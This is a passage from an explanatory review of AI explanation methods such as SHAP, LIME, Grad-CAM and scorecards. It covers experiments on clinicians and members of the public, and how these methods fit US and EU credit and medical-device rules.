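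In tests on real financial data, the accuracy lost by using a readable model varies widely. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen bad case as riskier than a good one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On card fraud, Psychoula and colleagues got 0.709 from boosted trees, 0.706 from a single decision tree and 0.533 from a logistic regression. On bond defaults, Zhang and colleagues got 0.99 from a random forest and from XGBoost, 0.94 from a decision tree and 0.64 from a logistic regression. The readable models therefore lost anywhere from almost none to most of the complex models' advantage over chance. The decision tree results support Rudin only if the trees were small enough to read. The tests also left out modern additive models, which fit curves and are probably the fairest comparison with boosted trees.

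Defenders of post hoc methods say that Rudin's argument about replacing the model applies best to LIME, which imitates the black box, while SHAP summarizes a prediction, and a summary can be accurate without being complete. They add that readable models have problems too, as Lundberg and colleagues found when a linear model put weight on irrelevant inputs, and that small trees and scorecards can rarely replace a deep network for raw images. They also argue that an imperfect explanation can still help a developer find errors, and Günther and colleagues consider its limits less troubling for that use than in legal or safety-critical settings.

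Günther and colleagues nonetheless give Rudin some support. They conjecture that a model allows useful local explanations for every case only if it is already simple, and they prove a version of this for tabular data. For an additive model, SHAP returns each input's points minus the average points for that input in the reference data, so the method is easiest to trust where a user could have read the points directly. But "simple" in their sense includes some models that are too big to read, such as a tree 12 levels deep, which is still shallow enough for SHAP to carry some information. SHAP can therefore be informative for some models that are more complex than a scorecard but simpler than an unrestricted black box.

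Interpretable models can also give different reasons for the same decision. If many models predict about equally well, a lender could refuse an applicant mainly for income using one scorecard and mainly for debt using another. Each explanation would accurately describe its scorecard's calculation, but the applicant's reasons would depend on which scorecard the lender happened to choose.

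## What happens when clinicians, loan staff and customers are given explanations

In controlled experiments, explanations usually raise people's trust in a model and sometimes make their decisions a little more accurate, but they rarely help people notice when the model is wrong. A faithful explanation can fail to do this as easily as an unfaithful one, because the reader still has to work out what it means for the case at hand.

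### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Al-Hammad and colleagues define trust as an attitude towards a system, and reliance as the influence its output has on a decision. Researchers usually measure reliance as agreement, or how often a person's final answer matches the model's. Accuracy is how often the final answer is right, and error detection is how often the person rejects a wrong prediction. Besides misplaced trust, Wong and colleagues describe under-trust, which develops when software gives so many unhelpful medication warnings that clinicians override them.

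A little arithmetic shows how these outcomes come apart. Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no questions with the help of a model that is right in a share $p$ of cases. The doctor agrees with the model in a share $a$ of the cases where it is right and a share $b$ of those where it is wrong. The doctor's accuracy is then

$$p\,a+(1-p)(1-b)$$

With $p=80\%$, $a=70\%$ and $b=40\%$, accuracy is 68%. If a persuasive explanation that gives the doctor no useful information raises agreement by 10 points whether the model is right or wrong, accuracy rises to 74%, while the share of errors the doctor catches falls from 60% to 50%. If the model were right only half the time, the same explanation would leave accuracy unchanged at 65%. Persuasion alone improves accuracy whenever the model is right more than half the time, so a study that reports only accuracy can't distinguish an informative explanation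 from a persuasive one.

Some experiments cannot show whether participants notice when an AI's advice is wrong. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants saw only correct advice, so measuring their accuracy was the same as measuring their agreement with the advice.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 33 imaging studies that measured trust explicitly, 24 of which found that explanations raised it. Of the 34 studies that measured decisions, 23 found an improvement. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions on purpose. Two had good results, two had bad results, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

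Even the 23 improvements overstate how much explanations help, because some studies compared doctors who had a prediction and an explanation with doctors who had neither. The review counts the study of 35 neurosurgeons as positive because their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap, but the heatmap added only 0.8 percentage points. Of the decisions they changed after seeing the heatmap, 31% got worse.

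Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to whether the model is right. According to *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised clinicians' trust by 17.5% compared with the AI's diagnosis alone. Average trust was 6.95 when the AI reported high confidence and 6.96 when it reported low confidence, but 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. Their trust seems to have depended much more on their own opinion of the image than on the AI's stated confidence.

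### Heatmaps beside a biased model

The best-known test of error detection is a randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, published in *JAMA* in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Two cases came without AI, six with a model's predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. For 226 participants, the predictions included an explanation.

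Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe how a research team tested error detection using some reasonably accurate models and others it had deliberately trained to be biased. One biased model predicted a high chance of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps, which for a biased model highlighted something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in an elderly patient.

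The Hospitalist reports that clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The table shows how the models changed that figure.

| Model | Change with prediction only | Change with prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmap raised accuracy by about two points in both rows. If clinicians had used it to catch errors, it should have helped far more with the biased model, which made many more of them. Instead, clinicians who saw the biased model's predictions with the heatmap were about 64% accurate, nine points worse than with no AI. Most of the loss from the biased predictions came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed more patients with conditions they didn't have.

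Jabbour had expected participants to notice such obvious heatmaps and ignore the predictions. One likely reason they didn't is that a heatmap marks an area of the image without explaining why it matters to the prediction. A clinician who sees colour over the bones has to work out that the model is estimating the patient's age and using it in place of signs of disease in the lungs. The participants were also not radiologists, who might have found the heatmaps easier to interpret.

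Other experiments had similar results. The imaging review describes one in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions reduced their reliance on wrong AI suggestions. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so Grad-CAM's coarse grid can't explain the result. An eye-tracking study found that doctors paid no more attention to heatmaps when the AI's advice was unsafe. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed, and the simplest version, without detailed explanations, worked best.

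### The same explanations for the public and for doctors

Explanations affect people differently depending on how much they already know. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this, since published in *Nature Medicine*. In the first, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12. Participants saw its prediction in one of four formats: with only a confidence level, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with similar images, or with a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

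| Format | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Change over all 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats rank in the same order in every column. Those that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong, as we would expect if explanations worked mainly by persuasion. Grad-CAM hardly differed from having no explanation. The differences in the last column were not statistically significant, but when the AI was wrong, the written explanation did significantly more harm than the prediction alone.

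On these figures, the written explanation works better than the prediction alone as long as the AI is right on more than about 58% of images. But this comparison counts all mistakes equally, and overlooking a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole. Most of the overall gain came from people correctly recognising harmless moles.

Participants were poor judges of the written explanations. When the AI was right, they gained more from GPT-4V's text than from the other explanations, especially when dermatologists had rated the explanations as low in quality. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, for example, the text supported the wrong answer with a plausible observation about the photograph, that one half of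 the mole did not match the other.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Without AI, they were right 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by about 21 percentage points, and the prediction alone helped most. The written explanation helped least, with accuracy about eight points lower than with the prediction alone, although that gap could easily be due to chance. Wrong predictions barely affected the doctors' accuracy in any format.

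Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, and it may be, but the doctors named the right disease only one time in nine, so a wrong prediction could not have lowered their accuracy much. Better evidence of resilience is that 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the doctors did. Written explanations also gave the doctors a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without AI.

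Xu and colleagues also looked at people they call deferential, who were right only on images where the AI was right. Among the public, these people were 65.8% accurate before they saw any AI advice, compared with 72.5% for the rest. This suggests that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. Part of the gap follows from the definition, though, because someone who ignores the AI but can't diagnose the two images it got wrong would also count as deferential.

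### When agreement rises and accuracy doesn't

An experiment with radiologists shows that people can follow advice more without making better decisions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone. The other three each received a different form of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

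The ranked list resembles the way doctors normally reason, by weighing alternatives. When the diagnosis at the top was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong, compared with 25% to 31% when they were given a wrong plain diagnosis. Radiologists given the list scored 2.5 points higher than the group without AI, and those given the plain diagnosis scored 5 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. In three of the seven cases where the top entry was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down the list.

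Step-by-step reasoning did much better, raising radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 points over working alone (plausible range 5.3 to 19.2) and by 7.2 points over the plain diagnosis. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time, no more often than with the plain version. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors correct the model's mistakes.

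That conclusion is plausible, but GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right compared with 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis. The extra correct case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues found that the advantage remained after they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it was no longer significant when they kept only cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in every format. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of advice helps radiologists, but weaker evidence that the explanation was the reason.

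### Designs that helped people catch mistakes

The two imaging studies with good safety results were both small, and both had clinicians compare evidence. In one, 16 readers saw similar past cases in place of a heatmap, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw the evidence for a diagnosis next to the evidence against it. Their diagnoses were more accurate, and their trust matched the AI's performance better, than with an ordinary prediction.

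In the dermatology experiment, by contrast, showing the public similar images increased the damage from wrong predictions, possibly because of how the software chose the images. Xu and colleagues' system retrieved only images with the same label as its own prediction, so a person whose mole the AI had called a melanoma saw only melanomas. Seeing similar-looking moles that were not melanomas would have let that person compare the two.

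Other results are mixed. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* describes a test in which clinicians diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Wrong predictions lowered the clinicians' confidence more when they came with an explanation. This is the desired effect, but the difference was too uncertain to rely on. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In one of those 11, explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. Explanations can therefore help clinicians detect errors, but not reliably.

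A simpler measure is to ask people for their own answer before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues tried both orders and found about the same final accuracy, but more people deferred fully to the AI when its answer came first. Among the public, the share was 8 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among doctors who saw written explanations, it was 19 points higher, but the groups had only about 19 doctors each.

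### Loan staff, fraud analysts and applicants

Lenders face the same question about error detection, but comparing explanations with expert opinion can't answer it. In *Explaining Credit Risk Scoring through Feature Contribution Alignment with Expert Risk Analysts*, El-Qadi, Trocan and colleagues (2021) asked four analysts at Tinubu Square, a French company that assesses businesses' credit risk, to divide 100 points among the inputs of a boosted tree model. The researchers ranked the inputs by total points, and this ranking differed in places from SHAP's.

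The model and the analysts may disagree because the model found a pattern that the analysts overlook, because it depends on a quirk of the data, or because the analysts described their own habits inaccurately. None of the analysts used a SHAP chart to assess a company, so the comparison doesn't show whether the chart would have made their decisions better or faster.

A trial with loan officers would also be harder to score than one with doctors, because a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Past loans with known outcomes include only approved applicants, but explanations might matter most for the refused ones. Fraud decisions are easier to score because cardholders can confirm which payments were genuine. However, an explanation could speed up an analyst's work simply by making the model's alerts easier to accept, so a useful trial would have to count missed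 frauds and wrongly blocked payments as well as minutes saved.

A refused loan applicant needs to be able to find any mistake in their file and know what to change. The imaging review describes a relevant experiment, though not one about loans, in which 118 non-experts saw either counterfactual images, LIME heatmaps or another kind of heatmap. Those who saw counterfactuals reported greater understanding, trust and satisfaction. This gives some reason to expect that customers would like counterfactuals, but not that they could act on them.

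The loan example suggests that the best format depends on what the applicant is trying to do. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 25%. The applicant with low income and high debt has a risk of 40%, and either a higher income or lower debt would get the loan approved. A letter that mentions only income gives correct advice, but if the lender had recorded the debt wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it. A SHAP chart would show both inputs. Anyone testing explanations on applicants should therefore plant errors in some files and count how many applicants find them.

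### How far the experiments carry over to practice

Most of these experiments leave out much of the job. The Michigan trial took place online, with participants younger than average for the profession. The doctors in Xu and colleagues' study saw a photograph but could not examine the patient or ask a question, which helps explain why they were right so rarely on their own. The imaging studies in the review were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and only four of the 51 studies tested explanations with real or nearly real patients.

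In one of those four, 45 emergency doctors received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19 during normal work. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. In another, doctors at three centres became significantly more accurate. Laboratory results may overstate both the benefits and the harms, because busy doctors can ignore advice that participants in an experiment have to read.

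The medical students in Xu and colleagues' study relied more on the AI than the primary care doctors did, so an experiment with students will probably exaggerate how easily experienced clinicians are misled. Members of the public, however, are a reasonable stand-in for patients and loan applicants, who also have little to check an explanation against.

Experiments also show participants many more errors than a good system would make in use. Xu and colleagues gave lay participants a wrong prediction on one image in six. A radiologist who sees one wrong prediction in a hundred may well be less alert, and would get less practice at recognising bad explanations. None of the 51 imaging studies followed clinicians over time, so it is unknown whether they learn to read heatmaps critically or gradually stop looking at them.

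## Whether the popular methods meet the rules for regulated decisions

The main US and EU rules on loans and medical software differ on who must receive an explanation and what it must contain, so a method can satisfy one rule and be of little use under another. None of them requires SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM by name.

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What it must contain | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
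| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A refused applicant | The specific principal reasons | Binding |
| US guidance on bank models (SR 26-2) | The bank's validators and its supervisors | Evidence that the model is sound | Not enforceable |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Someone subject to an automated decision, on request | How the system used their data to reach the result | Binding |
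| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Someone harmed by a decision that relied on certain high-risk systems | The role of the AI and the main elements of the decision | Binding once it applies |
| US 21st Century Cures Act | A clinician using decision support software | Enough to review the basis of a recommendation independently | A condition for avoiding device regulation |

### What a US lender must tell a refused applicant

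US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). The lender's statement, called an adverse action notice, must give the "principal reasons". Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but describes more than four as unlikely to help the applicant.

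The notice can be very short. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, how much the factor counted, or what the applicant should change. But America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation's statement that failing to reach a qualifying score is an insufficient reason.

Two CFPB circulars applied these rules to complex models. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. Under the second circular, released in September 2023 and published in the Federal Register the next year (CFPB, 2024), lenders may not choose the closest item from the checklist of common reasons on the regulator's sample forms if it isn't the real reason. For example, "insufficient projected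 income" would probably not be acceptable if a model refused someone because of their profession, and "purchasing history" would probably be too vague if a lender cut a credit limit because of where the customer shopped.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Lenders' duties did not change, because the 2023 circular itself stated that it imposed no legal requirements on them, and the statute, regulation and commentary remained. The commentary already requires lenders to disclose the actual reason even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The withdrawal "is not necessarily final", according to the CFPB notice quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in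 court. Lenders now have less guidance on how their duties apply to machine learning and probably less reason to expect federal enforcement.

### From SHAP values to the reasons in the letter

To turn a boosted tree model's SHAP values into a notice, a lender has to make at least six choices, most of which can change the notice. Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that neither the statute nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason.

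The first question is which part of the process to explain. Many lenders combine a model with fixed rules and human review. If a rule refuses everyone with a past bankruptcy, the commentary requires the lender to name the bankruptcy, whatever the SHAP chart shows. If the applicant passes the model but a loan officer then refuses, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score is borderline and the officer refuses after further review, the reasons must come from both the model and the review.

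Next, the lender chooses whether to explain the score or the yes-or-no decision. SHAP can rank the factors differently for each. In the loan example, debt ranked first for the score and income ranked first for the refusal.

The choice of reference data matters most, and the commentary offers some guidance on it. It describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average, and the principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. The average can cover either the applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark or all applicants.

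For an additive model, these are SHAP calculations under another name. If $f_i(x_i)$ is the number of points the applicant gets for factor $i$, and $R$ is the reference group, the SHAP value is

$$\phi_i=f_i(x_i)-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}f_i(r_i)$$

which is the applicant's points minus the group's average points. The commentary's two methods differ only in who belongs to $R$.

The main reason given for a denial can depend on which group the applicant is compared with. Say an applicant scores 10 points for income and 5 for debt on a scorecard. If all applicants average 14 and 20, the shortfalls are 4 and 15, and debt is the main reason. If applicants who barely pass average 32 and 18, the shortfalls are 22 and 13, and income is the main reason. A lender could defend either reason in a denial letter, even though anyone can read the model.

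The official methods don't strictly apply to a tree ensemble because it has no separate score for each factor. The commentary also accepts any method with "substantially similar" results, but it is unclear what the results should be similar to when the official methods can't be used. SHAP is a natural extension because it matches the official methods wherever those are defined. In the loan example, the applicant with low income and high debt has a risk of 40%, and the SHAP values depend on the reference group as follows.

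| Reference group | Credit to income | Credit to debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 5.25 | 9.25 | Debt |
| Everyone approved under a 15% cut-off | 26.25 | 6.25 | Income |
| Those who barely pass a 15% cut-off (high income, high debt) | 30 | 0 | Income |
| Those who barely pass a 25% cut-off (low income, low debt) | 0 | 20 | Debt |

The last two rows are the closest to the commentary's first method. Each gives a single reason, because the people who barely pass differ from the applicant in only one respect. With a 15% cut-off, that reason is also useful to the applicant, since paying off the debt would not have changed the decision. With a 25% cut-off, a higher income would also have led to approval, but the calculation leaves it out.

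Several researchers favour comparing the applicant with people who passed. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes Baseline Shapley, which uses one reference applicant instead of averaging over a large group. To compute it, the program swaps the reference applicant's values for the real applicant's in every order and records how the prediction changes. This needs only ordinary runs of the model. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) extends the idea to several passing applicants $r$, with weights $\omega_r$ that add up to one:

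$$C_j(x)=\sum_{r}\omega_r\,\phi_j(x,r)$$

Here $\phi_j(x,r)$ is the credit that input group $j$ gets when the applicant is compared with $r$, and the group with the largest $C_j$ is the leading candidate for the notice. The credits add up exactly to the gap between the applicant's score and the weighted average of the reference scores, but this doesn't show that the lender picked suitable people to compare with.

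A lender whose model has several hundred inputs must also decide how to group them, since applicants would learn little from five separate fields about credit cards. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that adding up the ordinary TreeSHAP values of the fields in a group doesn't, in general, give the group's value. Suppose a model takes 30 points off the score only when an applicant has a high card balance, a low card limit and a low income, and the reference applicant has none of these. Calculated field by field, each field gets 10 points, so the two card fields together get 20 and income gets 10. If the program instead treats the card fields as one unit, cards and income get 15 each, so cards are no longer the main reason. The lender also can't tell from a large group value whether to write "balance too high" or "limit too low".

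The lender then has to decide how many reasons count as principal. It can discard inputs that helped the applicant, but there is no natural cut-off among those that hurt. Retraining the model tends to keep the top input in place but reorder the middle of the ranking, so the fourth reason in a letter is usually the least stable. Finally, the lender has to word the reasons. The CFPB's sample form lists some, such as an insufficient number of credit references, but a lender whose model uses the time of day of the application would have to write its own wording for that input.

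A lender can probably defend a notice based on SHAP if it records these choices and applies them in the same way to everyone. The risk is that it sets them once in its software and nobody in the compliance department sees them.

### How the other methods do on the same notice

LIME fits the notice less well. Its coefficients estimate how the prediction changes near the applicant, which neither of the official methods measures. In the loan example, LIME ranked income first, while the comparison with all applicants ranked debt first, so a lender would struggle to call the results substantially similar. LIME's list can also change from one run to the next. Fixing the random seed would make the letter reproducible, but it would not make it more accurate.

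Counterfactuals can show applicants what to change, but they may omit reasons that lenders must disclose. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes SHAP and LIME as diagnostic because they show why a model rated someone as high risk but not which changes would be enough for approval. It proposes searching for the set of changes that would take an applicant the least effort, counting only inputs a person can alter. This advice is useful, but the search would leave out a past bankruptcy, which US law requires the lender to name if it was a principal reason for the refusal. A counterfactual can also omit a principal reason when several different changes would each be enough for approval and it mentions only one.

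| Method | Does it list the factors that counted against the applicant? | Main problem for a US notice |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Yes | The order depends on the reference group and on how the lender groups inputs |
| LIME | Approximately | The list can vary between runs and doesn't match the official methods |
| Counterfactual | Only those that the proposed change involves | It can leave out a principal reason |
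| Scorecard or other additive model | Yes, exactly | The lender still has to choose a reference group |

The table omits Grad-CAM because loan models rarely take images. The scorecard comes out best, mainly because the lender can check the reasons in its letter with a calculator. This also helps against deliberate abuse. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* connects the duty to give reasons with the law's purpose of preventing discrimination, since a lender could otherwise give an innocent reason when the real one was race or sex. The attack by Slack and colleagues, which hides a biased model from SHAP and LIME, would produce a letter with such a false reason.

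### What bank supervisors expect

A validator or supervisor wants to know whether the model works for sound reasons across the whole loan book, and can review a detailed explanation. In the US, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with two other banking regulators, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

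SR 26-2 gives explainability a small role. Validators are supposed to check a model's conceptual soundness, meaning its design, assumptions and choice of data. Where examining the theory behind a model is impractical, the guidance suggests other checks, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A bank could therefore present SHAP charts for a boosted tree model, or compare its predictions with another model's and present no explanation. The guidance doesn't rank the two options or recommend a method.

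The guidance is also not binding. The Federal Reserve states that it will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, though it can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, so each bank has to work out its own controls for them. For models bought from outside suppliers, the guidance describes understanding the design and testing the results as sound practice, but notes that the supplier may not share its code or data.

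Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, at the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed the older US guidance alongside rules from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. Only a couple of the documents mentioned explainability explicitly. Most implied it through expectations that directors understand a model well enough to challenge it, or that developers document its logic. The United Arab Emirates had the strictest rule on bought-in models, treating them as unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand them.

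The review also found that these rules require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. Firms have to check risky models more thoroughly, and a model that nobody can explain gets a higher risk rating.

Their paper lists five limitations of explanation methods:

- Inaccuracy: the explanation may not match how the model reached its decision.
- Instability: a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation.
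- Inability to generalise: an explanation may not hold for a wider population.
- No ground truth: there are no universally accepted measures of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- Misleading interpretations: a wrong explanation can look plausible.

The first two are technical faults that a bank can at least partly measure. The absence of ground truth is harder, because a supervisor who receives a SHAP chart and a conflicting LIME chart has no agreed test for choosing between them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors may need to ask for a suite of methods for complex models. A suite would serve different readers, but it can also give a firm more charts to choose from, so the firm should decide in advance what each method is for.

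Their main proposal is a trade. A supervisor would let a firm use a model that falls somewhat short of the explanation standard, provided that it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The firm would have to accept safeguards in return:

- frequent tests of whether the model gives stable, repeatable results, some of them by outsiders
- continuous monitoring of the model's outputs
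- stricter control of data and more human oversight
- circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme conditions
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly if it turns out to have serious flaws

The performance condition is harder to meet than it sounds. In the card fraud test by Psychoula and colleagues, a single decision tree did almost as well as boosted trees, so the gain would hardly justify a waiver. In Zhang and colleagues' test on bond defaults, boosted trees beat a logistic regression by a wide margin but a decision tree by a much smaller one. The result would depend heavily on which simple model the supervisor chose for the comparison, and a firm seeking a waiver has an incentive to propose a weak one.

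Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest tighter limits on models that set a bank's capital requirements. Supervisors could allow complex models only for some types of loan, or set a stricter floor on the capital figure. A floor limits the damage from a bad model without anyone having to explain the model.

Human oversight is the least convincing of the safeguards because, unlike repeatability tests and circuit breakers, it depends on a person noticing mistakes. In the experiments, clinicians who saw a model's explanation seldom caught its mistakes, and there is no obvious reason why loan officers would do much better.

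### Insurers and the UK regulator

A 2025 paper by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, names Shapley values and LIME as tools that supervisors could require before an insurer deploys a complex system. According to the paper, supervisors should recognise the limits of both. If the risk is high or the tools are inadequate, insurers could choose a simpler model, or use the complex one only to test and adjust a traditional model. Explanations should also be more technical for auditors than for policyholders.

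That recommendation is the closest any of these documents comes to endorsing the popular methods, but its own example could mislead customers. The insurers' association suggests telling a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. SHAP's percentages are shares of the gap between the customer and a reference group, though a customer could read them as fixed facts about the policy. In the loan example, debt accounts for 64% of the gap when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but only 19% when compared with everyone approved under a 15% cut-off. An explanation for customers should at least name the comparison, as in "compared with our average policyholder".

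The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has decided against rules specific to AI. In June 2026, FOW (2026) reported that the regulator was discussing governance, model testing, customer outcomes and explainability with firms, and would publish examples of good and poor practice. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed on 19 October and drew on supervisory work and on trials in which firms tested AI with the regulator's help. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a summary of a report by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the FCA's paper concentrates on three areas: the duty to give retail customers good outcomes, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Explainability is not one of the three, which suggests that the regulator treats it as a means to those ends. A UK lender would need to show that customers understood a refusal and could act on it, and a SHAP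 chart alone seems unlikely to do that.

### The European right to an explanation

The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. That person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question on 27 February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. The court ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not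 be enough. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

The court also said, as an example, that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual, so counterfactuals may fit the European right best, even though they fit the US notice least well. In the loan example, a lender could tell the applicant that a high income would have reduced the risk from 40% to 10%, and that paying off the debt would have reduced it to 20%. Both figures come directly from the model, so the lender doesn't have to choose a reference group.

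SHAP can help to meet the European standard, but the company would have to put the result into words and say what comparison it used. LIME is weak on the standard's word "actually" because its formula only imitates the model. In the loan example, it gave the applicant a slightly different risk than the model did. An interpretable model makes it easy to give an accurate explanation, although the ruling implies that a lender can't just send applicants its whole scorecard and leave them to work it out.

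The right depends on whether the decision is automated. An earlier ruling, against the German credit agency SCHUFA in December 2023, held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. But when a loan officer or doctor actually makes the decision and the model is only one input, this part of the GDPR generally doesn't apply.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of those cases. It gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit scoring, pricing of life and health insurance, and the triage of emergency patients. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide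 such a right.

Explaining the model alone would not satisfy the rule, because the lender must also explain what the model contributed to the decision. Suppose a loan officer sees a score of 40% and refuses the loan because the applicant's employer has just closed. A SHAP chart would explain the score in detail but would not show the reason for the refusal.

The Act as passed applies its rules to these high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The proposal does not postpone Article 86 itself, but the article covers only systems classified as high-risk under the part of the Act that would be postponed, so a delay would in practice delay the right as well.

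### What medical regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't require a heatmap or any other explanation before it clears a diagnostic device, and it has cleared triage tools that give radiologists only a yes-or-no flag. In 2024 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, manufacturers should tell users what a device is for, how they developed it and how well it performs, and describe its logic when that information is available. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices concentrates on data, validation and monitoring after sale.

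Explanation matters more in determining whether the FDA regulates software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A supplier of a risk score based on health records therefore has a commercial reason to explain the score.

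Showing SHAP values next to the score may not be enough to qualify for the exemption. The FDA's guidance also recommends a plain-language account of the algorithm and the data and studies behind it. SHAP values can show a doctor that lactate added eight points to a patient's sepsis risk, but not whether eight points is reasonable. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so adding Grad-CAM can't make that software eligible.

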